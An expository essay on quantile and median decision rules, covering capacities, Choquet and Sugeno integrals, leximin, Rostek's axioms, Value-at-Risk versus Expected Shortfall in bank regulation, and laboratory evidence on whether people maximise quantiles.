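A set of states is winning for a rule if the rule gives the value 1 to the list with outcome 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. For the median of three, a set is winning if it contains at least two states. Any monotone and covariant rule, including each of these 18, gives a list a value of at least c exactly when the states with outcomes of c or more form a winning set.

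To prove this, take an entry c that is not the lowest, and let a be the next entry below it. Let f send everything up to a to 0 and everything from c upwards to 1, with a straight line in between. Applying f gives a list with 1 where the original has at least c, and 0 elsewhere. Because f merges outcomes, it isn't a relabelling, but the argument for bounded payouts in the fourth section shows that a monotone covariant rule still commutes with it. So the new list has value 1 if the original has value c or more, and 0 if the original has value a or less.

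We can therefore evaluate any list by adding states from the highest payout down until they form a winning set. The value is the payout of the last state added. For the median of (0, 36, 100), the wet year alone is not a winning set, but the wet and normal years together are, so the value is 36.

An ordinary quantile is computed by the same procedure, with the winning sets determined by probability. Under the left quantile at level p, a set wins if its probability exceeds 1 − p. Suppose the dry, normal and wet years have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and p is 0.35. A set then needs a probability above 0.65 to win. The normal year together with either other year has probability 0.7 and wins, but the dry and wet years together have only 0.6 and do not. The quantile is therefore the smaller of the normal-year payout and the larger of the other two payouts.

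A capacity assigns every set of states a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the empty set and 1 for the whole, and never assigns a larger set a smaller number. Unlike a probability, it need not be additive. Assigning 1 to every winning set and 0 to every other set produces a capacity. In *Quantiles and Medians*, Chambers proved that the covariant and monotone evaluations are exactly the quantiles with respect to capacities. His article *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* also gives his other descriptions of the same rules, including one that takes the smallest payout in each winning set and then the largest of these. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) uses the smaller of x₃ and max(x₁, x₂) as an example. The winning sets in this example are those that contain the third state and at least one other, so the rule also equals the larger of min(x₁, x₃) and min(x₂, x₃).

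The same rules are a special case of two kinds of integral. One is the Choquet integral, which averages payouts with weights that come from a capacity. Starting from the best payout and working down, we weight each payout by the amount the capacity rises when we add its state. If the capacity is 0.3 for the wet year, 0.7 for wet and normal together, and 1 for all three, the crop is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 36 + 0.3 × 0 = 44.4, the ordinary mean. If the capacity takes only the values 0 and 1, all the weight falls on the payout whose state makes the set winning, and the integral is a quantile.

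The Sugeno integral replaces the sums and products with maxima and minima. For each payout c, it takes the smaller of c and the capacity of the states that pay c or more, and its value is the largest of these results. Payouts and capacities must share a scale from 0 to 1 because the integral compares them. With payouts 0, 0.36 and 1 and the capacities above, the value is 0.36. Taking cube roots raises the middle payout to about 0.711, but the states that pay at least that much have capacity 0.7, so the value is 0.7 instead of the 0.711 that covariance requires. Covariance fails because relabelling changes the payouts but not the capacities.

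*Invariant functionals on completely distributive lattices* (2009) proves that the nondecreasing functionals that commute with relabelling are exactly the Sugeno integrals whose capacities take only the values 0 and 1. The result also covers non-numerical outcomes, some of which may not be comparable with one another.

*Integral representation of invariant functionals* (Ovchinnikov and Dukhovny, 2000) derives the same integrals from continuity and covariance when there are infinitely many states. Candeal and Induráin use this result to describe people who rank lists without scoring them. Suppose a person's ranking of bounded lists is complete, transitive and continuous, is unchanged by every relabelling, and does not treat all lists as ties. Then either she never ranks a list below one that pays no more in any state, or she never ranks a list above one that pays no more in any state. In the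 first case, a Choquet integral with a capacity that takes only the values 0 and 1 represents her ranking. Assuming monotonicity would therefore only rule out the second case.

With infinitely many states, a covariant rule can rank two lists equally even though one pays more in every state, if covariance is required only for continuous relabellings. Candeal and Induráin give an example in which the states are the numbers between 0 and 1 and the rule ranks lists by their supremum. A list that pays x in state x pays more in every state than one that pays x², but both have supremum 1, so the rule ranks them equally. However, their definition of covariance also allows relabellings that jump, and the supremum rule does not satisfy that definition. Adding 1 to all payouts of 1 or more leaves the first list unchanged but turns a sure 1, with which it was tied, into a sure 2.

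### When a capacity comes from a probability

With three states, some probability always reproduces the winning sets. With four, this can fail. Suppose one forecaster thinks that only states 1 and 2 are possible and equally likely, and another thinks the same of states 3 and 4. A cautious farmer computes the right median under each forecast and uses the lower one. The right median of two equally likely payouts is the larger, so the farmer's rule is

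min(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄)).

The rule is monotone and covariant. A set wins if it contains at least one state from each forecast, so {1, 3} and {2, 4} win and {1, 2} and {3, 4} lose. If the rule were a quantile under a single probability, each winning set would have a higher probability than each losing set, so the two winning sets would have a higher total probability than the two losing sets. But each pair of sets contains every state exactly once, so both totals are 1, and the rule can't be such a quantile.

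Chambers found an additional condition, for finitely many states, under which a probability can replace the capacity. Any such condition has to rule out the kind of conflict in the example, which occurs when some number of winning sets and the same number of losing sets, with repetitions allowed, contain each state equally often. Ruling out these conflicts is also enough, because a standard result on linear inequalities then gives probabilities that make every winning set likelier than every losing one. A farmer who hedges between two forecasts satisfies covariance and monotonicity, but these don't imply the additional condition, so they don't by themselves commit anyone to having probabilities.

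Even when a probability exists, it is rarely unique. The middle value of three entries is the median under equal probabilities and also under probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, because in both cases any two states together have a probability above one half and no single state does.

### People instead of states

The entries can also be the welfare of different people, as in Chambers's original application. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked how to rank alternatives for a society given only each person's own ranking of them. Arrow's conditions, as Nebel sets them out, are that the method should work for all possible individual rankings, respect unanimity, compare two alternatives using only the rankings of those two, and have no dictator. Arrow proved that no method meets all of them. Amartya Sen attributed this to a lack of information, because we can't tell from individual rankings whether one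 person is better off than another.

If we may relabel each person's welfare by a different increasing function, the relabeling can change who is better off, so the only continuous covariant rules are those that always return the same person's welfare. If we must relabel everyone's welfare by the same increasing function, it remains meaningful to say who is better off, and all the rules built from minima and maxima are covariant.

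Treating people equally then singles out one position in the distribution. Rostek credits the economist Kevin Roberts with introducing this idea in 1980 under the name rank dictatorship. For some rank k, one alternative is better for society than another whenever the k-th worst-off person is better off under it, even if a different individual holds that rank under each alternative. This holds for social rankings that depend only on people's welfare, treat everyone equally, stay the same when any increasing transformation is applied to everyone's welfare alike, and favour an alternative that makes everyone better off.

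We can use Arrow's theorem to show why one rank is decisive. Suppose the worst-off person's welfare always lies between 0 and 10, the next person's between 20 and 30, and the best-off person's between 40 and 50. A single relabelling of welfare levels can stretch each band differently, so comparisons between people add no information for these lists. By Arrow's theorem, one band is therefore decisive. The ranking treats people equally, so this band belongs to a rank rather than a person. We can get from these lists to any others by moving one rank at a time, so the same rank is decisive for all lists.

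Rank dictatorship doesn't determine how to rank lists that tie at the decisive rank. Leximin, for example, compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if they tie, and so on. It ranks (0, 40, 40) above (0, 36, 100), whereas the minimum alone treats them as equal. Leximin uses only comparisons of higher and lower, so every relabelling preserves it, and it is a rank dictatorship of the worst-off. But no covariant evaluation represents it, because no numerical score does. For each number a, the lists (a, a + 1) and (a, a + 2) would need different scores. The gaps between these scores can't overlap for different values of a, since leximin ranks every list with a higher minimum above both. Each gap would therefore contain its own fraction, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers.

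The theorems that lead to quantiles and capacities therefore do not apply to leximin, although it fully satisfies the ranking version of the requirement. Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (1/n, 10) above (0, 100) for every n, but ranks the limit (0, 10) below (0, 100). Merging outcomes can also reverse its rankings. It ranks (1, 10) above (0, 100), but raising every welfare level below 1 to 1 turns the second list into (1, 100), which it ranks above (1, 10).

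In return, leximin counts every improvement. Candeal and Induráin prove that, with more than one person, no continuous ranking that is unchanged by all relabellings can always prefer an alternative that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A continuous score for (1, 2, 3) must be one of its entries, or a monotone function of one, so a small enough rise in any other entry leaves the score unchanged. For someone who accepts invariance because welfare levels can only be ordered, this counts against requiring such a score, since ordinal welfare doesn't call for one and using one forces society to ignore gains to everyone outside the decisive rank.

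### Recovering probabilities from choices

Chambers's capacities describe a person's rule for evaluating payouts. Rostek starts instead with a person's choices among acts. In Leonard Savage's framework for decisions without given probabilities, an act assigns each state an outcome, which need not be a number. She asks when such choices reveal both a quantile level and a probability.

Her central axiom, pivotal monotonicity, requires every act to have a pivotal event, on which it pays a single outcome. Replacing the worse outcomes with any that are no better than the pivotal one, and the better outcomes with any that are no worse, does not affect the person's choices. For a median maximiser who gives the three kinds of year probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the normal year is pivotal for the crop that pays (0, 36, 100). This maximiser is indifferent between that crop and one that pays (30,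 36, 5000), but prefers one that pays (0, 40, 100). The axiom already implies that an act's certainty equivalent is one of its possible outcomes.

Three of the other four axioms are fairly standard. The ranking of acts is complete and transitive, the person is not indifferent among all acts, and a continuity condition lets her divide events ever more finely. The remaining axiom, comparative probability, concerns bets on two disjoint events E and F. If the person strictly prefers receiving the better prize on E to receiving it on F, then changing what happens outside both events must not make her strictly prefer receiving it on F.

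The farmer with two forecasters violates this axiom. Suppose state 1 pays 100 and state 4 pays 0. He would rather have a further 100 in state 3 than in state 2, because {1, 3} wins and {1, 2} doesn't. If instead state 4 pays 100 and state 1 pays 0, he would rather have the further 100 in state 2. Rostek shows that dropping the axiom leaves quantile maximisation with respect to a capacity, so the axiom's only effect is to make beliefs additive. Researchers who collect people's expectations in surveys can therefore use the axiom to test whether those expectations are probabilities.

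Savage's method of finding probabilities doesn't work for quantile maximisers. He infers that E is more likely than F if a person would rather bet on E. But if E has probability 0.3 and F has probability 0.2, a median maximiser values a bet of 100 on either at 0. She bets as if every event were either impossible or certain. Rostek solves this by adding a third event G, disjoint from both, to each bet. If G has probability 0.25, the bets win with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the median maximiser prefers the first. Rostek ranks all sufficiently small events this way, derives their probabilities, and then finds the probabilities of larger events by dividing them into small ones.

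The continuity axiom implies infinitely many states because finding a suitable G for every pair requires events of every size. If a person's choices satisfy the axioms and her quantile level is strictly between 0 and 1, those choices reveal both that level and her probabilities.

The extreme levels differ because a person who maximises the worst possible outcome (maxmin) or the best (maxmax) cares only about which events are possible. We learn nothing from adding G to a bet unless the enlarged event covers everything possible. Rostek finds that many capacities fit these choices equally well, even if we use a different one for each act. Such a person still meets the usual formal definition of probabilistic sophistication, and Rostek suggests that the definition should require a unique and additive probability.

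De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences*, give axioms for quantile maximisation with finitely many states and a quantile level strictly between 0 and 1. They aim to separate tastes from beliefs, and in their model the level alone expresses a person's attitude to risk. A finite state space fits the farmer's problem better than Rostek's infinite one, but it makes that separation harder to observe.

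Two farmers choose only among crops whose payouts depend on whether the year is dry, normal or wet. One gives these years probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and maximises the 0.35-quantile. The other gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and maximises the left median. For both, a set of years wins if it contains the normal year and at least one other, so they always make the same choices. An observer can't tell from their choices whether the first farmer is more cautious or just has different beliefs.

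A bet that includes a coin toss can distinguish the two farmers. It pays 100 if the year is normal, or if it is wet and a fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The first farmer gives winning a probability of 0.55, below the 0.65 he needs, so he values the bet at 0. The second gives it 0.625, above the 0.5 she needs, so she values the bet at 100.

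## What quantile rules cost as guides to choice

Suppose the worst outcome of the running lottery changes from 0 to a loss of 1,000,000. The ticket now loses 1,000,000 with probability 0.3, pays 36 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 with probability 0.3. Its mean falls from 44.4 to about −299,956, while its median stays at 36. A person who ranks prospects by the median still prefers this ticket to a sure 35.

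Ordinal covariance makes this unavoidable. Let f leave every outcome from 36 upwards unchanged and stretch the outcomes below 36 so that 0 becomes −1,000,000. Since f is a relabelling that fixes 36, an evaluation that assigns 36 to the old ticket must also assign 36 to the new one.

If an insurer offers to cover the loss for a premium of 1, the insured ticket pays −1, 35 or 99. Its median is 35, compared with 36 without insurance, so the median maximiser turns the offer down. She would do the same if the premium were one cent.

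At a lower level, the same problem arises with less likely disasters. A person who maximises the left 0.05-quantile refuses the ruinous ticket but ignores any disaster with a probability below 5%. Only the worst-case rule, at level 0, takes every possible disaster into account, and it does so regardless of how unlikely each one is. Rostek observes that people who followed this rule would not invest or drive.

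Kou and Peng (2016), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, use a similar example against Expected Shortfall. If a pedestrian has a tiny chance of being killed by a car and we count death as an infinite loss, Expected Shortfall is infinite and the pedestrian should never go out, while a quantile of the loss stays finite. The example depends on the infinite loss. If the loss is very large but finite, Expected Shortfall rises with the chance of being hit and so favours quiet streets over motorways, while a quantile treats them alike as long as both chances are below its tail probability.

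### Two bonds

A bond loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% Value-at-Risk is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least 0.95, which is 0 because the bond loses nothing with probability 0.96. Two such bonds that default independently both survive with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, which is below 0.95, so the Value-at-Risk of the pair is 100.

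| Holding | Probability of some loss | 95% Value-at-Risk | 95% Expected Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.04 | 0 | 80 |
| Two units of the same bond | 0.04 | 0 | 160 |
| One unit each of two independent bonds | 0.0784 | 100 | 103.2 |

An investor who minimises Value-at-Risk therefore puts all her money into one bond. The gap in Value-at-Risk between diversified and concentrated holdings widens with portfolio size. A hundred independent bonds have a Value-at-Risk of 700, because the probability that at most seven default is just above 0.95. A hundred units of one bond have a Value-at-Risk of 0, despite a 4% chance of losing 10,000.

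Kou and Peng reply that a well-known textbook example of this kind disappears at levels above 98%. The problem also disappears for the two bonds at the 99% level, where each bond has a Value-at-Risk of 100 and so does the pair. But a stricter level only moves the problem to safer bonds. If each bond defaults with probability 0.008, its 99% Value-at-Risk is 0, while a pair suffers a loss with probability 0.0159 and has a Value-at-Risk of 100.

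### Risk aversion and downside risk

Economists usually call a person risk-averse if she never prefers a lottery to receiving its mean for certain. No quantile maximiser with a level above 0 meets this description. Someone who maximises the 0.2-quantile is cautious by most standards, yet she prefers a 90% chance of 100 to a sure 90, because the lottery's 0.2-quantile is 100. At any level p above 0, a quantile maximiser likewise prefers a lottery to its mean if the chance of winning is between 1 − p and 1. Giving her a concave utility function doesn't change her choices.

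Rostek argues that quantile maximisers care about downside risk, the probability of falling below a given outcome. She uses Manski's single-crossing comparison of distributions and obtains the same result, that the lower a person's quantile level, the more averse they are to this risk. The level runs from extreme aversion at 0 to extreme tolerance at 1, so we can rank any two quantile maximisers by their levels. The comparison doesn't require a mean or numerical outcomes, so it also applies to careers and grades.

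Rostek points out that the level is independent of wealth, unlike most measures of risk aversion under expected utility. For a person with square-root utility and no other money, the running lottery is worth 29.16. If she already has 1,000, it is worth about 44.0, because losing out matters less to her. A median maximiser values it at 36 in both cases. Independence from wealth makes the level easy to estimate and compare, but it also means that a quantile maximiser values a gamble the same whether she is a millionaire or could be bankrupted by it.

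### Regulators and coherence

The two-bond example is a standard objection to Value-at-Risk in banking. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed the four properties of coherence, and quantiles violate one of them, subadditivity. Artzner and colleagues wanted subadditivity because, as Kou and Peng quote them, "a merger does not create extra risk".

Rostek thinks that this objection applies to a particular use of quantiles. Firms usually maximise the mean and use Value-at-Risk as a constraint, so the objection shows that Value-at-Risk is a poor summary of what mean maximisers care about. It doesn't show that a person who really cares about a quantile is making a mistake, because she doesn't value diversification for its own sake. Rostek is right that such a person is consistent, but that gives a bank's creditors no reason to want the bank to maximise a quantile.

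Kou and Peng dispute subadditivity itself, citing Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch as one that may well have created extra risk. They add that a subadditive capital rule rewards mergers, which can produce banks that are too big to fail, and that splitting a bank into subsidiaries may keep one unit from bankrupting the rest. These are good reasons to doubt that merged firms always need less capital, but weaker reasons for a rule that prefers a hundred units of one bond to a hundred different bonds.

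Another reply is that violations of subadditivity are rare. *Subadditivity re–examined* uses theory and simulations to show that Value-at-Risk is subadditive in most practical applications. Kou and Peng report similar results for the far tails of asset returns with heavy but not extremely heavy tails. These results are reassuring for a portfolio of shares. But bonds, loans and insurance policies have ordinary returns most of the time and occasionally lose a lot, and for them whether subadditivity fails depends only on how the default probability compares with the quantile level.

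The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing 99% Value-at-Risk with 97.5% Expected Shortfall in banks' internal models of market risk. According to *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE*, the committee's main reason was that Expected Shortfall better captures tail risk. The change makes almost no difference for normally distributed losses, where the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but it matters for rare large losses. A position that loses 10,000 with probability 0.008 and nothing otherwise has a 99% Value-at-Risk of 0 and a 97.5% Expected Shortfall of 3,200.

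The committee's standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them, which they have done at different speeds. Japan and Canada had the new market-risk rules in force by the spring of 2024, while the European Union decided in 2025 to postpone its start to January 2027. Value-at-Risk has also kept other uses, and Fadina and colleagues wrote in late 2022 that firms still applied it widely in capital calculations, performance analysis and backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes.

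### The case from comparing forecasts

Some arguments for Value-at-Risk don't assume that outcomes can only be ranked. Kou and Peng, for example, start from two requirements, one on how a measure treats risks that cannot hedge each other and one on how we check forecasts.

Two losses are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions from one state of the world to another. Suppose X is less risky than Y, and a third loss Z is comonotonic with both. Kou and Peng require that X mixed with Z remain less risky than Y mixed with Z in the same proportions, since Z offsets neither X nor Y. Together with monotonicity, law invariance and two technical conditions, this requirement gives the rules that distort probabilities and then take the mean, up to a constant factor. The mean, every quantile and Expected Shortfall are all such rules.

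The second requirement is elicitability, which means that some scoring rule has its lowest expected score when the forecast is the true value. Suppose a forecast of c gives the lowest expected score under each of two distributions. The expected score under a probability mixture of the two is a weighted average of the separate expected scores, so c is also the best forecast for the mixture. If two distributions have the same value, their mixtures must therefore have that value too.

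Expected Shortfall fails this test. At the 50% level, it is the average of the worst half of payouts. A sure 0 then has the value 0, and so does a ticket that pays −50 with probability 0.25 and 50 otherwise, since its worst half consists equally of both outcomes. If a fair coin decides which of the two a person gets, the result is −50 with probability 0.125, 0 with probability 0.5 and 50 with probability 0.375. The average of its worst half is −12.5.

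Kou and Peng prove that the mixture condition leaves four kinds of rule: the mean, quantiles, weighted averages of the left and right quantile at one level, and weighted averages of the smallest and largest outcome. Also requiring elicitability, with a convention that picks the smallest of several equally good forecasts, leaves only the mean and the left quantiles of the loss. This second requirement rules out the midpoint median.

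The theorem does not support ordinal covariance, because the mean, which lacks that property, satisfies all its conditions. It leaves a choice between the mean and Value-at-Risk, and only Value-at-Risk can be set to look at the tail. How much the theorem matters to a regulator depends on how much the regulator needs elicitability. Expected Shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Kou and Peng report that Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved it elicitable jointly with Value-at-Risk, so analysts can score forecasts of the pair.

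Kou and Peng consider this insufficient. In one of their examples, a bank forecasts Value-at-Risk correctly but understates Expected Shortfall, while a benchmark model forecasts Expected Shortfall correctly but understates Value-at-Risk by the same proportion. Under one scoring rule, the bank's pair of forecasts scores better even when it understates Expected Shortfall by up to 45%. Both pairs contain an error, so this ranking of the pairs isn't wrong, but a supervisor can't tell from it which model forecasts Expected Shortfall better.

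One proposed risk measure is median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond Value-at-Risk. At the 97.5% level, it equals the 98.75% Value-at-Risk. In one comparison, it varied less with the choice of model than Expected Shortfall did. Two models of S&P 500 returns differed only in the shape of the distribution of daily shocks. For a $1 million portfolio, they gave an Expected Shortfall of $20,586 and $22,690, but a median shortfall of $19,715 and $20,826.

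They respond to the complaint that median shortfall also ignores the size of losses beyond a quantile by arguing that Expected Shortfall can miss large losses too. A loss of 100 with probability 0.01 and a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.0001 both have a 97.5% Expected Shortfall of 40. But Expected Shortfall stays the same here because the loss becomes rarer as it grows. Median shortfall is 0 in both cases, and would still be 0 if the loss grew to 10,000 and kept its probability of 0.01.

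### The case from protecting creditors

A firm's capital position is its assets minus its liabilities at the end of a period. Shareholders keep any surplus, and creditors bear any shortfall. In *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets*, He and Peng (2018) conclude that a capital test meant to protect creditors should be surplus-invariant, meaning that if one firm passes, another whose shortfall is never larger should pass as well.

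Expected Shortfall breaks this rule. Suppose a firm ends with +100 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The worst 2.5% of cases average (−1 + 1.5)/0.025 = 20, so the firm passes a test that requires this average to be at least 0. If the surplus falls from 100 to 10, the average becomes −34 and the firm fails, although its creditors face the same losses. A test based on 99% Value-at-Risk passes the firm in both cases, since its probability of default is 0.01 in each.

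He and Peng add law invariance, a technical closure condition and conicity, which means that multiplying a position by a positive constant doesn't change whether it passes. They prove that the only such tests are, in essence, limits on the probability of default. The main idea of the proof is short:

1. Start from a position that passes, and multiply it by a large constant. By conicity it still passes, with an enormous shortfall whenever the firm defaults.
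2. Any firm that defaults in the same states with a smaller shortfall must pass too, by surplus invariance.
3. By law invariance, the particular states don't matter, only their probability.

The first step discards the size of the creditors' losses, so a test meant to protect creditors treats a firm that may leave 1 unpaid the same as one that may leave a billion unpaid, provided they are equally likely to default. This is mostly due to conicity. He and Peng note that dropping it allows many other surplus-invariant tests. For example, a regulator could cap the expected amount that a firm leaves unpaid at a fixed sum. This cap accounts for the size of losses and ignores the surplus, but someone has to choose the sum and adjust it for currency and inflation.

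He and Peng also consider a stronger property than conicity, namely that changing currency does not affect the result even when the exchange rate is uncertain. Limits on the probability of default have this property because multiplying a position by a positive exchange rate never changes its sign.

### Infinite means and exaggerated reports

Rostek notes that quantiles also remain usable without a finite mean, and that requiring one can be a problem in non-life insurance, finance and the study of incomes. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/√x for every x of 1 or more. Its mean is infinite, and so is its Expected Shortfall at every level, but its 95% Value-at-Risk is 400.

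Diversification does harm when losses are this extreme. If two people pool independent losses of this kind and each pays half, each share exceeds x with probability √(2x − 1)/x, which is larger than the single-loss probability 1/√x for every x above 1. The 95% Value-at-Risk of a share is about 800, twice that of a single loss. Value-at-Risk is correct not to be subadditive here, because each person is better off alone. Kou and Peng cite similar results for heavy-tailed asset returns. However, to show that Value-at-Risk is usually subadditive, they also quote the view that losses with infinite means are an extreme situation. If that view is right, Value-at-Risk's advantage for such losses is also confined to extreme situations.

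The median's insensitivity to extreme values is useful when people have a reason to exaggerate. Rostek imagines a planner who asks citizens how dense a motorway network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. She assumes that their wishes are uniformly distributed. If the planner builds the average of the answers, people exaggerate to pull the average towards their own wishes. Among five citizens, someone who wants 0.55 does best by reporting 0.75, and someone who wants 0.6 or more reports 1. If the planner builds the median, nobody gains by misreporting. In Rostek's simulations the median gives higher expected welfare for every population size, even though the planner wants to maximise total welfare. Her assumption that wishes are distributed symmetrically favours the median, because it puts the median wish close to the average wish in a large population.

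### Do people choose by quantiles?

Evidence that people follow a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is wise. In *Do people maximize quantiles?*, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) compared quantile maximisation with expected utility in a laboratory and found that the quantile model did better for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure. Their 2020 working paper of the same title describes the design in detail and reports shares of 30% to 50%.

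In the first part, 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona each made 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid $6 or $10. Lottery B paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices, and $2 or $24 in the other half. The probabilities varied in steps of 0.1. The researchers fitted a quantile level and, separately, a utility function of the form x^γ to each student's choices, then counted how many choices each model predicted correctly. The quantile model did better for 19 to 25 students and expected utility for 35 to 40, depending on a cut-off in the classification. The average difference in accuracy was under one percentage point and not statistically significant. The average estimated quantile level was 0.42.

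In each of the eight rounds of the second part, the students picked one of six rules for a computer to follow for them. Three were expected-utility rules, which maximised average earnings, the average square root of earnings or the average square. The other three were quantile rules, which maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% (the median) or 75% chance of earning. This method needs no statistical model of the students' errors. The most popular rules were average earnings and the median. Nineteen students chose quantile rules in at least five rounds, 29 chose expected-utility rules that often, and 13 split evenly. Only 10 students chose quantile rules in at least seven rounds, and 12 chose expected-utility rules that often. The other 39 did neither, so most students didn't stick to one kind of rule.

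Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 while keeping the other prizes the same is a relabelling, so a quantile maximiser should make the same choices in both halves of the first part. But the students as a group chose Lottery B more often when its top prize was higher, though the increase was smaller than expected utility with a fixed γ predicts. The fitted quantile levels hardly changed, whereas the fitted γ fell from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men. One explanation is that people become more risk-averse at higher stakes. Another, which the working paper raises, is that some people ignore the top prize, and fitting expected utility to their choices wrongly makes this look like risk aversion.

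The study is limited by its small sample of students. It counted a student as a quantile maximiser if the quantile model fit their choices better than expected utility with a one-parameter utility function, and it did not test models in which people distort probabilities. The main reason to doubt that quantile maximisation is wise is that it can lead people to overlook ruinous outcomes, but the experiment did not test whether these students would do so, because the smallest payoff was 50 cents.

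Portfolio choice is a sharper test because the models make very different predictions. Suppose a median maximizer divides her money between the running lottery and a safe asset that pays 30 and has the same price. If she puts a fraction w into the lottery, her median payout is 30(1 − w) + 36w = 30 + 6w, so she puts in everything. If the safe asset pays 40, the median is 40 − 4w and she puts in nothing. *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) shows that quantile investors generally put either all or none of their money into a safe asset.

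A quantile maximiser may diversify between two risky assets. If two independent assets each pay a uniformly distributed amount between 0 and 100, an equal split raises the 0.1-quantile from 10 to about 22.4 and lowers the 0.9-quantile from 90 to about 77.6. A cautious person who maximises the 0.1-quantile therefore prefers the split to either asset alone, unlike the investor with the two bonds.

In *Experiments on portfolio selection*, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) gave 71 students 90 tasks of this kind online and compared quantile maximisation with mean-variance preferences, which trade off a higher mean against a lower variance. The data favoured mean-variance preferences when grouped by person, but mostly favoured quantile maximisation when grouped by task. The students came closer to quantile maximisation when one asset was plainly better, and tended to diversify when the two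 were hard to tell apart, even if one dominated the other. As the return on a safe asset rose, they moved money into it gradually instead of all at once.

### Plans over time

Another difficulty is that quantile maximisers can abandon their own plans when they make a series of choices. Suppose a median maximiser has a 60% chance of reaching a second stage and otherwise gets nothing. At the second stage she can take a sure 40 or a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. At the start, planning to take the ticket gives her a 42% chance of 100, with a median of 0, while planning to take the sure payment gives a median of 40, so she plans to take the 40. If she reaches the second stage, the ticket has a median of 100, so she takes the ticket instead.

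People who maximise the mean don't have this problem, because the average of the averages at later stages is the overall average. The same is generally not true of medians.

De Castro and Galvao avoid the problem by defining the value of a plan recursively. With c for consumption in the current period, the value today is

V(today) = u(c) + β × Q(V(tomorrow)),

where Q is the quantile at the person's level, given what she knows today, and β is a discount factor that gives the future less weight. She works backwards. She first finds the best choice at each last stage, assigns that stage its value, and then takes the quantile of those values at the stage before. In the example, the second stage is worth 100, and a 60% chance of 100 has a median of 100, so she plans from the start to take the ticket. Her plans are consistent because each choice uses the value that she will use herself when she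 gets there. And since quantiles are monotone, improving a later stage never makes the plan look worse today.

The recursive median is consistent, but it can value a gamble at its prize even when winning is unlikely. In the example, the recursive value is 100, although the chance of getting 100 is only 42%. With ten stages, each with a 60% chance of going on, and a prize of 100 at the end, the recursive median is still 100, although the chance of winning is about 0.6%. A single draw with the same chance of winning would have a median of 0. The recursive rule still commutes with relabelling when all payment comes at the end, but it is no longer law-invariant, because its value depends on the steps in which a person learns the outcome as well as on the distribution of the final payout.

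Covariance also fails when payments come at several dates, because the formula adds utilities. Suppose β = 1 and one plan pays 36 now and 36 later, while another pays 0 now and 100 later, both with certainty. With linear utility the totals are 72 and 100, so the second plan is better. With square-root utility they are 12 and 10, so the first is better. The quantile level still determines the person's attitude to risk, as De Castro and Galvao stress, but to choose between now and later she also needs to know how much the differences between outcomes matter to her.
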